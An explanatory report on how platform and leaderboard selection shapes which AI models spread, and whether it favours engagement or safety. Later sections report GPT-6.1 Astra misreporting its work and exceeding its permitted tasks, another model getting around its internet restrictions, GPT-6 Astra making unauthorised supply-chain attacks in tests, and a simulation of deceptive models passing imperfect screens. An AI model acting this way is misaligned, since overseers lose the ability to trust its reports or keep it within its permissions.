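LMArena puts the gain at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and argues that it fades as new votes come in. Singh and colleagues report much larger but inconsistent gains from a simulation, with about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. LMArena objects that the result depends on how much the simulated versions differ, which the researchers chose arbitrarily.

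A rough calculation supports a smaller figure. If the margins for the identical copies are 95% intervals, the standard error is about 11 points. The highest score among 27 equally good versions would then be about 21 points too high on average, until more votes arrived. A gain of 100 points from ten versions would require the scores to have a standard deviation of about 65 points, far more than noise would produce, so most of that gain would come from real differences between the versions. Finding the best version is useful, as LMArena argues. But when four models are within 17 points of each other, even a temporary gain of 10 or 20 points can change their order.

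The two sides also disagreed about access. Singh and colleagues say only a few preferred companies could test many versions. LMArena says every provider could do so if the site had capacity, and that its policy had been public since March 2024. Both sides had a stake in the dispute, since several of the researchers work for Cohere, which submits its own models to the site, and LMArena was defending its product.

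Private tests also give companies data on what voters ask and prefer. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI and Google each received about a fifth of all the site's data, while 83 open-weight models together received 30%. In one experiment, they raised the site's share of a model's training data from zero to 70%, and the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena replies that this doesn't show how much a company would gain on the real leaderboard, because ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and uses a language model as the judge.

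In April 2025, LMArena's leaderboard ranked a version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick that wasn't the one people could download. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model "to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025), and then added the downloadable version. A platform that adopted Maverick because of its original rank would have installed a different variant from the one that earned the score.

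Arena's rules are now stricter, but companies can still test several unreleased versions and receive the results privately (Arena, 2026). If a company later releases one of those models, Arena marks its score as preliminary until enough new votes come in. A company that puts a model on the leaderboard just before its public release must confirm in writing that the listed and released versions are identical. These rules should limit lucky scores and mismatched models, but they don't reveal how many versions a company tried.

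### How often is the top model the best?

Leaderboards that use fixed questions have a similar problem. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, examined 394 pairs of neighbouring models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which averages scores from six tests. In 391 pairs, the gap was too small to show that the higher-ranked model was better, even assuming nobody had tested extra versions in private.

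The median gap was only 0.17 standard errors. With no other information about the two models, the higher-ranked one would be better about 57% of the time. A platform that chose between neighbours by rank would be close to the 60% row of the earlier table, where a worse newcomer still has an 8% chance of taking over.

First place was clearer, with a lead of 2.61 standard errors. Whether that lead holds after correcting for private testing depends on how similar the hidden versions were. Versions of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so testing 27 of them gives fewer chances of a lucky score than testing 27 unrelated models. Yang and Chen estimate that 27 related versions are equivalent to 5 to 19 independent ones, depending on the assumed similarity.

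A platform that installs the top model may therefore do better than one that relies on small differences among lower-ranked models. It would also benefit from running its own tests on the tasks its customers care about, since a model can lead on average and still be poor at reading medical notes.

### Several platforms, one ranking

Errors in a ranking do more damage when several platforms follow it. Suppose five equally large platforms each choose between an established model and a newcomer, and each picks the better one 60% of the time.

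| Outcome | Independent choices | All follow one ranking |
|---|---|---|
| All five adopt a better newcomer | 8% | 60% |
| All five adopt a worse newcomer | 1% | 40% |
| No platform adopts a better newcomer | 1% | 40% |
| No platform adopts a worse newcomer | 8% | 60% |

A shared ranking makes a complete takeover much more likely, but it favors better models less strongly. A better newcomer is nearly eight times as likely as a worse one to win all five platforms when they choose independently, but only 1.5 times as likely when they share a ranking. If one independent platform overlooks a good model, the model still has a chance on the others, though a bad model gets more chances too.

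The Herfindahl-Hirschman index is 0.2 in both cases, so it can't distinguish five independent judges from five copies of one judge.

The eight worlds in the music experiment were independent and had the same songs and similar visitors, but the songs' success varied from one world to another, so luck must have played a part. If all the visitors had seen a single shared count, there would have been one set of hits, and their success might have looked inevitable.

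Nobody appears to have measured how closely AI platforms follow the same rankings. If several platforms promote a model soon after it tops a leaderboard, they may have copied the ranking, or their own tests may also have found the model to be the best. Their response to a corrected score would be better evidence. If a leaderboard lowers a model's score to correct a counting error and several platforms then demote the model, they are probably following the ranking, because the model hasn't changed.

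## Does selection through platforms favour engagement?

Companies select for engagement when they train models and when they decide which version to release. OpenAI did so in April 2025 and had to withdraw the resulting version within days. There is much less evidence that engaging models displace others after release, and nobody appears to have shown that concentrated distribution makes such displacement more likely.

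### What engagement measures

Companies measure engagement in several ways:

- ratings, such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on an answer
- session length, in minutes or messages
- retention, the share of users who return within a day, a week or a month
- spending, on subscriptions or tokens

Session length, return visits and profit can move in different directions. Someone who asks when the last bus leaves and gets the right answer in ten seconds has a short session and a good reason to come back, while someone who has to rephrase the question four times has a longer session. Under a flat monthly subscription, long sessions also raise the company's costs without raising its income.

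Engagement is a fair sign of usefulness when people can tell whether they got what they wanted. *Towards AI Search Paradigm* (2025) reports a test of a new AI search system on 1% of web traffic at Baidu, the Chinese search engine. People changed their queries 1.45% less often than with the old system, and the number of daily users rose by 1.85%. In another search test, *SERM* (2026) found that negative feedback fell by 1.2% and 14-day retention rose slightly, by 0.04%.

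Ratings are less reliable when people want comfort or agreement. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined real conversations with AI models and found that those flagged as potentially disempowering the user received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. A rating records how an answer feels at the time. For example, a user might give a thumbs-up to a chatbot that encourages them to send their boss an angry email, before they know how the boss will respond.

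### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an early assessment of how this happened. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also included more recent data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI gave no separate results for each change, so it is unclear how much of the problem came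 from the ratings.

OpenAI's tests before release did not detect the update's sycophancy, which none of the tests required for release measured. The update generally did well on OpenAI's standard sets of test questions, and users seemed to like it in an A/B test, which compares people given the new version with people using the old one. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results and launched the update.

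By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI said in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It also said a single default couldn't suit the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week. A few days later, it promised to test for sycophancy before release and to block a launch over problems with a model's behaviour, even if the A/B tests looked good.

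### Training, release and spread

The added reward signal changed one model's behaviour during training, without any model replacing another. The A/B test later helped OpenAI decide whether the finished update should replace the existing version. Both kinds of selection took place inside OpenAI.

Selection between released models is different. It happens when, for example, a developer replaces one company's model with another's, and the fitness r in a replacement graph describes this kind of selection. The sycophantic GPT-4o never had to compete this way, because OpenAI made it the default and then removed it.

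Retention also differs from fitness, because a person who opens an app every day doesn't copy its model into another slot. Their loyalty may make the developer slower to replace the model, which reduces deaths, but births increase only if other developers notice the app's success and adopt its model. Some OpenRouter customers stayed with Claude for months, and subscribers' complaints brought GPT-4o back. These cases suggest that a popular model can be hard to replace, but they don't show that engagement spread either model to new slots.

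*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Meta, gives an unusually detailed account of selection inside a company. It describes 15 successive versions of a model for the AI characters that people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Annotators ranked answers by how engaging they were, and Meta trained the model to produce answers like the highest-ranked ones. Meta also chose some training examples by predicting whether a user would continue the conversation or give a thumbs-up.

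Meta then tested new versions on users for seven days at a time. It measured breadth, based on how regularly people used the characters during the test, and depth, based on how much they were used by people who used them at all. Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch in July 2024 raised both. The version with the largest gain in breadth raised it by 8.8% and depth by 11.2%. New features contributed to some of the gains, such as letting the characters generate images on request, which raised breadth by 1.7%.

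Between the first version and the last, the share of answers with a positive tone also rose from about 45% to 60%, and the share containing emojis more than tripled. Needless refusals of real users' requests fell from over 20% to under 5%. But the seventh version scored 50.5% on a mathematics test, compared with 68.0% for the Llama model that Meta had started from.

The twelfth version failed. Depth fell by 2.9% and breadth hardly changed, although Meta's reward model, which predicts the answers people will prefer, had scored this version higher in 70.7% of comparisons on users' conversations. Nie and colleagues conclude that they had optimised it too heavily for the reward model's scores. It also used many emojis, which Meta reduced in later versions. An engagement test can therefore weed out annoying habits, but only those that make people use the product less.

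### A market of twenty agents

Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, studied selection between variants without training any model. They created populations of 20 agents that all ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts. In each round, every agent received the same arithmetic problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936). The market worked as follows:

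1. Each agent starts with 1,000 units of currency and earns 100 for any answer it submits.
2. In the accuracy market, a wrong answer costs 500 units. In the token market, wrong answers cost nothing, but each token that the agent writes costs one unit.
3. An agent whose balance falls below zero goes bankrupt and leaves the market.
4. The researchers choose one of the five most profitable survivors at random, have Claude rewrite its prompt with some variation, and give the new prompt to a replacement agent.

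Prompts are inherited, rewriting varies them, and profit determines which ones survive and spread. The agents were not told about the payments or the risk of bankruptcy and had no memory of earlier rounds, so they couldn't plan around the rules.

The researchers also ran a neutral condition without payments, in which they removed two agents at random each round and replaced them with rewritten copies of randomly chosen agents. They ran each condition ten times, for 25 rounds each time.

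| Condition | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round | Tokens per answer, first round | Tokens per answer, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy market | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Token market | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Neutral | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

At first, the average agent lost over 200 units a round in both markets, enough to bankrupt it within five rounds. By the last round, the average agent was making a profit of about 70 units in the accuracy market but still losing about 60 in the token market, so bankruptcies continued there.

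The token market neither rewarded nor penalised accuracy, but accuracy still collapsed. Claude is more likely to get a long multiplication right if it writes out the steps, and the prompts that saved the most tokens instructed it not to. One late prompt included the words "Silence is mandatory". Across all 1,751 agents, accuracy and token use had a correlation of 0.82. Biologists call traits like these correlated traits, because selection on one also changes the other.

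Token use, the unrewarded trait in the accuracy market, rose by 42%. But it also rose in the neutral condition, and the final difference between the two was small enough to be chance. Claude may tend to make prompts more thorough when it rewrites them. Selection is a safer explanation for the fall in accuracy in the token market, because accuracy rose in the neutral condition.

The token market also eliminated most families of prompts. In eight of its ten runs, every agent in the last round descended from a single founder. On average, the largest family made up 93% of the final population, compared with 32% in the neutral condition. Both conditions replaced about two agents a round, so faster turnover can't explain the difference.

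Each replacement began with a vacancy, as in death-birth updating, but profit affected both which agents disappeared and which were copied. Any of the five most profitable agents could fill any vacancy, so the population had no graph. The experiment also used only one model and one kind of task, and Pilgrim and colleagues adjusted some settings in a pilot.

Neither market rewarded engagement. The experiment is relevant because a platform that selects for engagement could accidentally change another trait, if the two are linked in the underlying model. It doesn't show which traits might be linked to engagement.

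### Training to win an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested what happens to honesty when models learn from an audience's preferences. They trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, to write three kinds of message:

- a sales pitch based on a description of an electronics product on Amazon
- a campaign statement based on a political candidate's biography
- a social media post based on a news article

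GPT-4o mini simulated the audience by playing 20 people with different personalities, each of whom chose between two messages. El and Zou trained the models on the message that most of the audience preferred. In a second method, called text feedback, the models also learned to predict the audience's comments.

The trained models then competed against their untrained versions on new products, candidates and articles. GPT-4o checked the messages for false or misleading claims. The table gives the results for text feedback. A gain of 5 points means the trained model won 55% of its contests.

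| Task | Model | Gain in points | Messages with false or misleading claims, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Populist rhetoric in the campaign statements also increased, from 27% to 30% for Qwen and from 23% to 25% for Llama. Posts that encouraged harmful behaviour became slightly more common. All this happened even though the models were instructed to stay truthful.

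The study's abstract makes the trade-off sound larger and neater than it was. It reports that a 7.5% boost in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation, a rise from 1.7% to 4.8% of Qwen's posts. For elections, it pairs Llama's gain of 4.9 points with a 22.3% rise in disinformation from Qwen under the other training method, where the gain was only 2.4 points.

Success and dishonesty didn't always go together. Llama's social media posts became more popular and more accurate, while Qwen hardly improved at sales but misrepresented products more often. Some of the damage may therefore come from the extra training rather than from the audience's preferences. Training a model on randomly chosen messages would help to separate these two effects, as the neutral condition did in the simulated market.

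El and Zou checked one result with real people. In 520 of 925 comparisons (56%), people said the trained Llama's description would make them more likely to buy the product than the untrained model's. This supports the gain in sales appeal, although the participants didn't buy anything.

*Moloch's Bargain* is good evidence that training on approval can make a model less honest. It doesn't cover competition between released models, where buyers could notice the false claims and switch suppliers.

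### What people choose and return to

When people can choose, many prefer a sycophantic model. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people discussed a personal problem with three unlabelled versions of an AI. One agreed with them, one stayed neutral and one challenged their views. 54.6% said they would most like to keep talking to the sycophantic version, mainly because it seemed to understand them and was easy to talk to. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people rated themselves 13% more likely to use a model again for similar questions if it had been sycophantic.

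Ibrahim and colleagues also followed 1,364 people for three weeks, and those assigned to an AI talked to it every other day. People given the sycophantic AI rated their satisfaction with real-world social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those given the neutral one. The difference was small, and the two groups spent about the same amount of time with other people. Still, the version that most people preferred brought no measurable benefit outside the conversations. Because the researchers set the schedule, the study can't show whether sycophancy makes people return more often.

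Two field studies from September 2026 observed whether people came back. *AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy* (2026) tested a persona designed to build a relationship with the user. The persona increased the number of later sessions for socialising by 51% and for practical tasks by 11%, with no clear effect on sessions for exploring knowledge. The share of people who had any later social session rose by only 1.2 percentage points.

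*Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (Zhu, Cahn and colleagues, 2026) describes work on Ash, a mental health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, which employs most of the researchers. They trained a model to predict how users would react to each possible reply, including whether they would agree, gain an insight, complain or return within a week. They then tried different ways of weighting those reactions in simulated conversations.

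Rewarding agreement alone achieved 95% of the predicted retention gain from rewarding a mixture of 26 signals. It also led simulated users to write shorter messages and express less distress, which Zhu and colleagues interpret as users revealing less about themselves, not feeling better. The 95% is only a rough guide, because the researchers say their retention predictor can rank options but not measure how much they differ.

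They chose the mixture for the real test, which gave the new version to about 6,700 users and the old one to as many others. Over three weeks, the share who returned within seven days rose by 2.6 percentage points. Sessions became 19% shorter, and total time spent per user didn't change significantly. Users agreed with the chatbot more often, but also reported more insights and more positive feelings.

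This result is encouraging because a company raised retention without making people talk for longer. The test didn't measure symptoms, and signs of general distress didn't fall, so it isn't evidence of better mental health. The result also suggests that optimising for long-term satisfaction may not fully fix sycophancy. If agreement alone can bring people back, a company that rewards retention instead of thumbs-up ratings may still produce a sycophantic model.

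People can also keep using chatbots heavily without benefiting from them. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed chatbot users twice and found that, among the 439 who answered both times, more intensive use at the start predicted more social use later. It also links sustained companionship to lower well-being, through less contact with other people. But loneliness may explain both the heavier use and the lower well-being, and a survey can't fully rule this out.

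### Buyers who want something else

A company that uses a model to process insurance claims has no reason to want long conversations, since it usually pays by the token. It can also compare the model's decisions with those of its own staff. Programmers can run the code that a model writes and see whether it works. An engaging model that gets claims wrong or writes broken code should therefore lose slots to a less engaging but more reliable one.

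Routers can have the same effect. OpenRouter's rules for choosing hosts and models have used price, speed, reliability and benchmark scores, none of which directly favours models that keep people talking. Developers who keep a version because it passed their tests also reward reliability.

But selection for low cost in the token market can also do damage. Pilgrim and colleagues point out that most real systems charge for tokens or limit them, and that poor answers are more likely to survive where nobody checks them. A firm that uses a model to summarise 10,000 documents a day and reads 20 of the summaries might switch to a cheaper model without noticing that the new one leaves things out.

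Whether selection favours engagement depends more on the buyer's goal than on whether the buyer is a business. The developer of a companion app may choose whichever model keeps its subscribers longest, even if it buys that model through the same router as an insurer.

These pressures could cancel out. Suppose developers of consumer apps adopt a flattering model 10% more readily than its rival, while other businesses adopt it 10% less readily. If each group fills half of all vacancies, the flattering model has almost no overall advantage. It could still take over the consumer apps if their developers rarely copied models from the other group.

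### The missing link to concentration

None of these studies compared concentrated distribution with a more dispersed alternative. OpenAI's control of ChatGPT's default model helps explain how the sycophantic GPT-4o reached so many people in two days, and how OpenAI could remove it almost as quickly. It doesn't explain why the model became sycophantic, because a company with 5,000 users could have added the same reward signal and misread the same kind of A/B test.

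When one company controls the default, whether selection favours engagement depends on how the company chooses a version. If it relies on ratings, it will tend to choose flattering versions. But if it blocks those versions before release, as OpenAI now promises to do, they may never reach the public, even if most people would have chosen them.

A first test would be fairly easy to run because the code for the simulated market is public. Researchers could put the same 20 agents on a star graph and keep the payments unchanged. The death-birth results suggest that selection would be weaker on the star and that accuracy in the token market would fall less. This prediction is uncertain because profit also affects which agents disappear.

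Testing the idea on people would require a platform's help. The platform could set a single default model in some randomly chosen regions and let users in other regions choose among several, with the same models available to both. If independent judges found that the models in use became more sycophantic under the single default, that would be evidence that concentration itself has an effect.

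## Does selection through platforms favour safety?

Selection favours safety where buyers want it or where somebody who controls distribution insists on it, but neither condition holds everywhere. People have published thousands of open models altered to refuse fewer requests, though these seem to make up a small part of use. Platforms and developers have kept some harmful models from the public, but others have reappeared on a different site.

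### Demand, cost and admission

Safety can make a model more attractive, make it less attractive, or decide whether it may compete at all.

A hospital that would be liable for a dangerous answer has a reason to choose a cautious model, and if such buyers are common, caution raises a model's fitness. But a crime novelist whose model refuses to describe a poisoning may switch to a less cautious one. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reports that users of popular chatbots complain about refusals of harmless requests.

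A gatekeeper can block a variant however much users want it, and even partial blocking can greatly reduce the variant's chance of taking over. Suppose users copy an unsafe variant 20% more readily than the established one, but a hub blocks a quarter of the copies. The variant's effective fitness is then 1.2 × 0.75, or 0.9. In a well-mixed population of 100 slots under birth-death updating, its chance of taking over falls from about 17% to three in a million. If the hub blocks only a tenth of the copies, the effective fitness is 1.08 and the chance is still about 7%.

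But a variant can do harm without filling every slot. A model that writes working malware is dangerous even if it never holds more than three slots in 100. The number of slots a variant ever reaches, and who controls them, can matter more for safety than its fixation probability.

### Open models altered to refuse less

Companies that release open models usually train them to refuse dangerous requests, but anybody with the files can undo much of that training. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, searched Hugging Face for language models whose names, tags or descriptions suggested that this had been done. By 9 September 2025 he had found 8,608, about 0.4% of the models on the hub. Some may have been made for other purposes, because his search terms included "roleplay".

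He tested 20 of the altered models and five ordinary ones on 50 unsafe requests about subjects such as election disinformation and crime. The altered models complied with 80.0% of the requests and the ordinary ones with 19.2%. An earlier version of the study put the altered models' rate at 74.1%, according to 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026). The selection favoured large and recent models, so the average for all 8,608 could differ, but the gap is too wide to depend on these details.

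10a Labs surveyed models published on Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026. Until November 2025, developers published about 89 newly altered models a month. Then a tool appeared that automated the work, and the rate rose to about 338 a month. The number of accounts producing them grew from roughly 640 to more than 1,055.

Michigan Public reports a similar rise for one common technique, from about 600 models in 2024 to over 6,000 by May 2026. These are counts of uploads. A jump in uploads after a new tool comes out shows that altering models became easier, but it doesn't show that more people wanted the altered models.

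Counts also depend heavily on the definition. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) includes models that never had safeguards, such as Mistral-7B-v0.1, which alone had about 20 million downloads.

| Survey | Data up to | What it counted | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | March 2025 | Language models without effective safeguards, whether altered or not | 11,598 |
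| Sokhansanj | September 2025 | Language models described in terms that suggest altered safeguards | 8,608 |
| 10a Labs | March 2026 | 3,471 altered models and 8,164 compressed copies of them | 11,635 |

The rows don't form a trend. 10a Labs also used a language model to sort its 17,727 candidates and didn't check the results against human judgement, so its total could be too high or too low.

### Copies and their makers

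More than two-thirds of the models in the 10a Labs survey are compressed copies, which matter only if they behave like the models they came from. Lin and colleagues tested a small sample and found that compressed copies answered 68% of harmful requests without refusing, compared with 72% for their parent models. This is better evidence of inheritance than a shared licence or list of languages, because it comes from tests of behaviour rather than labels.

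Nor is the change random. Like the drift towards permissive licences, it is something people do on purpose and in one direction.

10a Labs found that one account had made 36% of the copies and the top three had made 52%. The largest takes requests from users and converts models partly automatically. Another of the three has a collection of more than 26,000 models, of which altered models are a small part. A repackager that converts nearly everything will spread altered models without singling them out.

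Downloads are concentrated too. In Sokhansanj's data, five accounts had 60.6% of the downloads and 20 had 85.8%. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index for these accounts is at least 0.09, equivalent to at most 11 accounts with equal downloads, compared with 18 to 22 for the hub as a whole.

### How much do people use them?

The altered models in Sokhansanj's study had 43.1 million downloads in total. One ordinary model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had 38.4 million. Longpre and colleagues counted 2.2 billion downloads on Hugging Face over roughly the same years, which would put the altered models' share at about 2%. The two studies counted downloads differently, so the 2% is only an order-of-magnitude estimate.

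Downloads are an especially poor guide to private use. *The ATOM Report* points out that a large deployment may count as a single download if its owner stores the model locally.

Applications give a somewhat better idea of where these models end up. 10a Labs found 1,643 GitHub projects that used, recommended or defaulted to an altered model. It classed a quarter as openly malicious, such as those built for fraud or hacking, and the rest as having both good and bad uses. The projects average only about seven stars (GitHub's equivalent of a bookmark), so many may have hardly any users.

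Developers started about 30 of these projects a month in mid-2024 and 140 to 188 a month by late 2025. The growth sped up in mid-2025, several months before the automated tool came out. 10a Labs links this growth to Ollama, a program that installs models on a personal computer with a single command. Ollama appears in the instructions of 43% of the projects, while direct downloads from Hugging Face appear in only 14%. One family of altered models powers 30% of the projects, mainly because Ollama's catalogue offers it by default.

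The timing fits a pattern seen elsewhere in AI distribution, where an easy route into a slot often matters more than the number of models on offer, but timing alone can't prove that Ollama caused the growth. In a replacement graph, Ollama would increase the weight of some edges without making the models better.

In October 2025 Sokhansanj found only one altered model among the 529 on OpenRouter, the main commercial router. This may be because business customers prefer models with safeguards, but hosts may also have declined to offer altered models, or people who use them may have wanted the privacy of their own machines.

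Some companies sell the lack of safeguards as a feature. Venice.ai commissioned an altered model and offers it in a catalogue of 144 models that also includes GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, according to 10a Labs. If Venice published each model's share of requests, readers could see which kind its customers choose when both are equally easy to reach. Its customers are an unusual group, though, since many presumably came for the uncensored models.

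These surveys show that the supply of altered models has grown quickly. They don't record what each altered model replaced, so they don't show that altered models are replacing safer ones.

### When one site bans a model

*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, a hub for image models. Nearly all were made to produce realistic images of a particular person. People had downloaded the models 14.9 million times since November 2022. Some of the people depicted weren't famous, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

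The researchers then labelled 15,349 models based on two popular image generators, Stable Diffusion and Flux. Of the 2,083 that imitated real people, 96% imitated women.

| Base model | Hub | Models imitating real people | Their share of downloads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | Hugging Face | 0.28% | 0.05% |
| Stable Diffusion | Civitai | 11% | 8.5% |
| Flux | Hugging Face | 14.5% | 3.3% |
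| Flux | Civitai | 35% | 21% |

Hugging Face prohibited content published without the explicit consent of the people it represented. Civitai banned sexual or suggestive images of real people, but it allowed a model that could make such images as long as the pictures advertising the model were not sexual or suggestive.

The stricter rule may help explain why Hugging Face had so few of these models, but the platforms and samples also differed in other ways. Civitai attracts people who make images, and its sample contained only add-on models, the type people most often use for deepfakes. Hugging Face still hosted nearly 200 of these models despite its rule, and Hawkins and colleagues suggest that it mostly acted on complaints.

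Civitai did enforce a strict ban on photorealistic depictions of minors. The ban seems to have worked, since the researchers found no models designed to produce them.

*Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) states that Civitai later banned all deepfake content involving real people, and cites reports that about 5,000 of the banned models moved to Hugging Face. That is about 15% of the number Hawkins and colleagues had counted on Civitai. If few of the others were reposted elsewhere, the ban removed most of the models from easy public access.

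It is hard to be sure of that, because people who had already downloaded a model could keep using it or share it privately. The more popular models may also have been the most likely to move, and if the 5,000 included most of them, the ban would have reduced use by much less than 85%. Comparing downloads before and after the ban would give a better answer than counting models.

The move also shows the limits of a written rule. The models went from a site that had begun to prohibit them to Hugging Face, where an existing consent requirement already prohibited them but did not keep them out.

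### Removing models from a hub

Language models are difficult to remove for a similar reason. Lin and colleagues found that Hugging Face had flagged only 16.5% of the models they surveyed as violating its content policy. A third of the models had also spread to at least one of the five other platforms the researchers checked.

One of the three largest repackagers had made 936 copies of altered models, or 11% of the total. Its profile and models were gone from Hugging Face by the time 10a Labs published its survey in September 2026. The survey doesn't explain who removed them or why. It states that copies persist elsewhere, but not how many of the 936 were still available in another form.

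Repeated copying makes removal harder even for a diligent hub. Suppose a hub finds and deletes each copy of a model with a probability of 90%, independently of the others. If there are ten copies on different accounts, at least one survives about 65% of the time, compared with 10% for a single copy. Other people made roughly 1,800 compressed copies of one developer's 192 altered models, or about nine per model, so ten versions of a model isn't an extreme case.

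Acting against repackagers would have a wider effect than acting against the people who alter models, most of whom publish only one. By contrast, banning a few people on Civitai would have achieved little, because the most active uploader of celebrity models accounted for less than 3% of them. But a repackager's software can be set up again under another name. Michigan Public reports that the developer of the automated tool told NPR he wants to keep it accessible if hubs start deleting altered models.

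App stores add another approval step, but only for the apps they distribute. A website needs no approval from Apple or Google. Lin and colleagues identified 52 web applications that ran models without effective safeguards, for purposes that included erotic role-play and malicious code.

### A model that OpenAI held back

A company can also stop a model before anyone outside has it. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October in ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests, where it sometimes misreported what it had done, and that it went beyond the tasks it had permission to perform.

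The model was better in other ways. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that it was less likely to give up before finishing a job. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to make a model push through obstacles while keeping it within its permitted limits.

Safety could lower uptake in this case. A programmer who leaves a model to fix a bug overnight wants the bug fixed by morning, not a question about whether the model may open another file. GPT-6.1 Astra might therefore have spread quickly if OpenAI had released it, although nobody can tell from internal tests how customers would have reacted.

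The decision prevented that competition. GPT-6.1 Astra never got a public slot, whereas the sycophantic version of GPT-4o reached users before OpenAI withdrew it. OpenAI still had a newer model to offer, because GPT-6.1 Sol came out the day after the announcement.

But shelving a release doesn't end a model's influence. OpenAI planned to keep refining the underlying model, and Digital Trends notes that the work could shape later versions of GPT-6. A company can also have accidents with models it never releases. During training on 20 September, another OpenAI model got around restrictions on its internet access and reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that OpenAI said this model wasn't GPT-6.1 Astra.

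It is also unclear how consistent OpenAI's standard is. Before OpenAI released an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, the UK's AI Security Institute tested it in simulated cybersecurity tasks. The model completed an unauthorised attack on a software supply chain in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol (Eastern Eye, *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*). The results show that a model can pass one company's release checks and still take unauthorised actions in another organisation's test. They don't show that the release was a mistake, because the institute ran the tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards and the model may have detected that it was in a simulation.

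### Models that only pass the test

A gate can screen models only as well as its test allows. In *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, Eicher (2026) examined how a population of models evolves under an imperfect test.

Each simulated model holds a set of "beliefs". Each belief has a signal, which measures how much it helps the model on the test, and a value, which measures how much good or harm it does in the world. A belief is deceptive if its signal is positive and its value is negative. Models with higher test scores are more likely to become parents of the next generation.

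The quality of the test depends on the correlation, ρ, between signal and value. In the simplest version, the share of deceptive beliefs at the start is

**1/4 − arcsin(ρ)/(2π).**

The share is 25% if the test is useless (ρ = 0), still about 10% at ρ = 0.8, and zero only if the test is perfect.

Selection on the useless test raised the deceptive share to about 35%, because it removed beliefs that scored badly and kept those that scored well, whether good or bad. Stronger selection made the population settle sooner, but the final deceptive share stayed between 19% and 21% across the whole range of selection strengths. If this carries over to real platforms, a network that amplifies selection would spread high-scoring models without making them any safer.

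In a later version, Eicher drew the beliefs from benign, deceptive and neutral groups. Benign and deceptive beliefs had equally good signals on average, and neutral beliefs had weaker ones. When deceptive beliefs made up 10% of the pool, their final share was about 32%.

The deceptive share rises partly because selection removes neutral beliefs. If a pool contains 45 benign, 45 neutral and ten deceptive beliefs, removing all the neutral ones raises the deceptive share from 10% to 18% (10 out of 55), even if selection doesn't favour deceptive beliefs over benign ones. The simulated figure is higher, probably because Eicher's final count includes any belief with a good signal and a negative value, including some from the neutral group. The increase from 10% to 32% therefore overstates how much selection favoured deception.

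Eicher also tried to improve the tests. Making them steadily better at detecting a belief's true value lowered the deceptive share by 4.4 percentage points but also lowered test scores. Adding questions aimed at common deceptive beliefs didn't help by itself, and the models' average true value fell. Only a combination of better detection, changing questions and mutation (random changes to the beliefs that models inherit) raised true value and reduced deception by 8.7 points without lowering scores.

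Scores in the simulation measure success on the test, not usefulness to customers, so the lower scores don't establish the economic cost that Eicher attributes to them. A model that had been scoring well through deception should score lower when detection improves. Mutation alone also raised scores by more than better detection lowered them, so it may have made up the loss in the combined version.

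Real models don't hold separate beliefs with fixed values, and the simulation has no graph. The simulation still supports the narrower point that a platform that admits models by their test scores should improve the test before giving the scores more weight.

### One gatekeeper or ten

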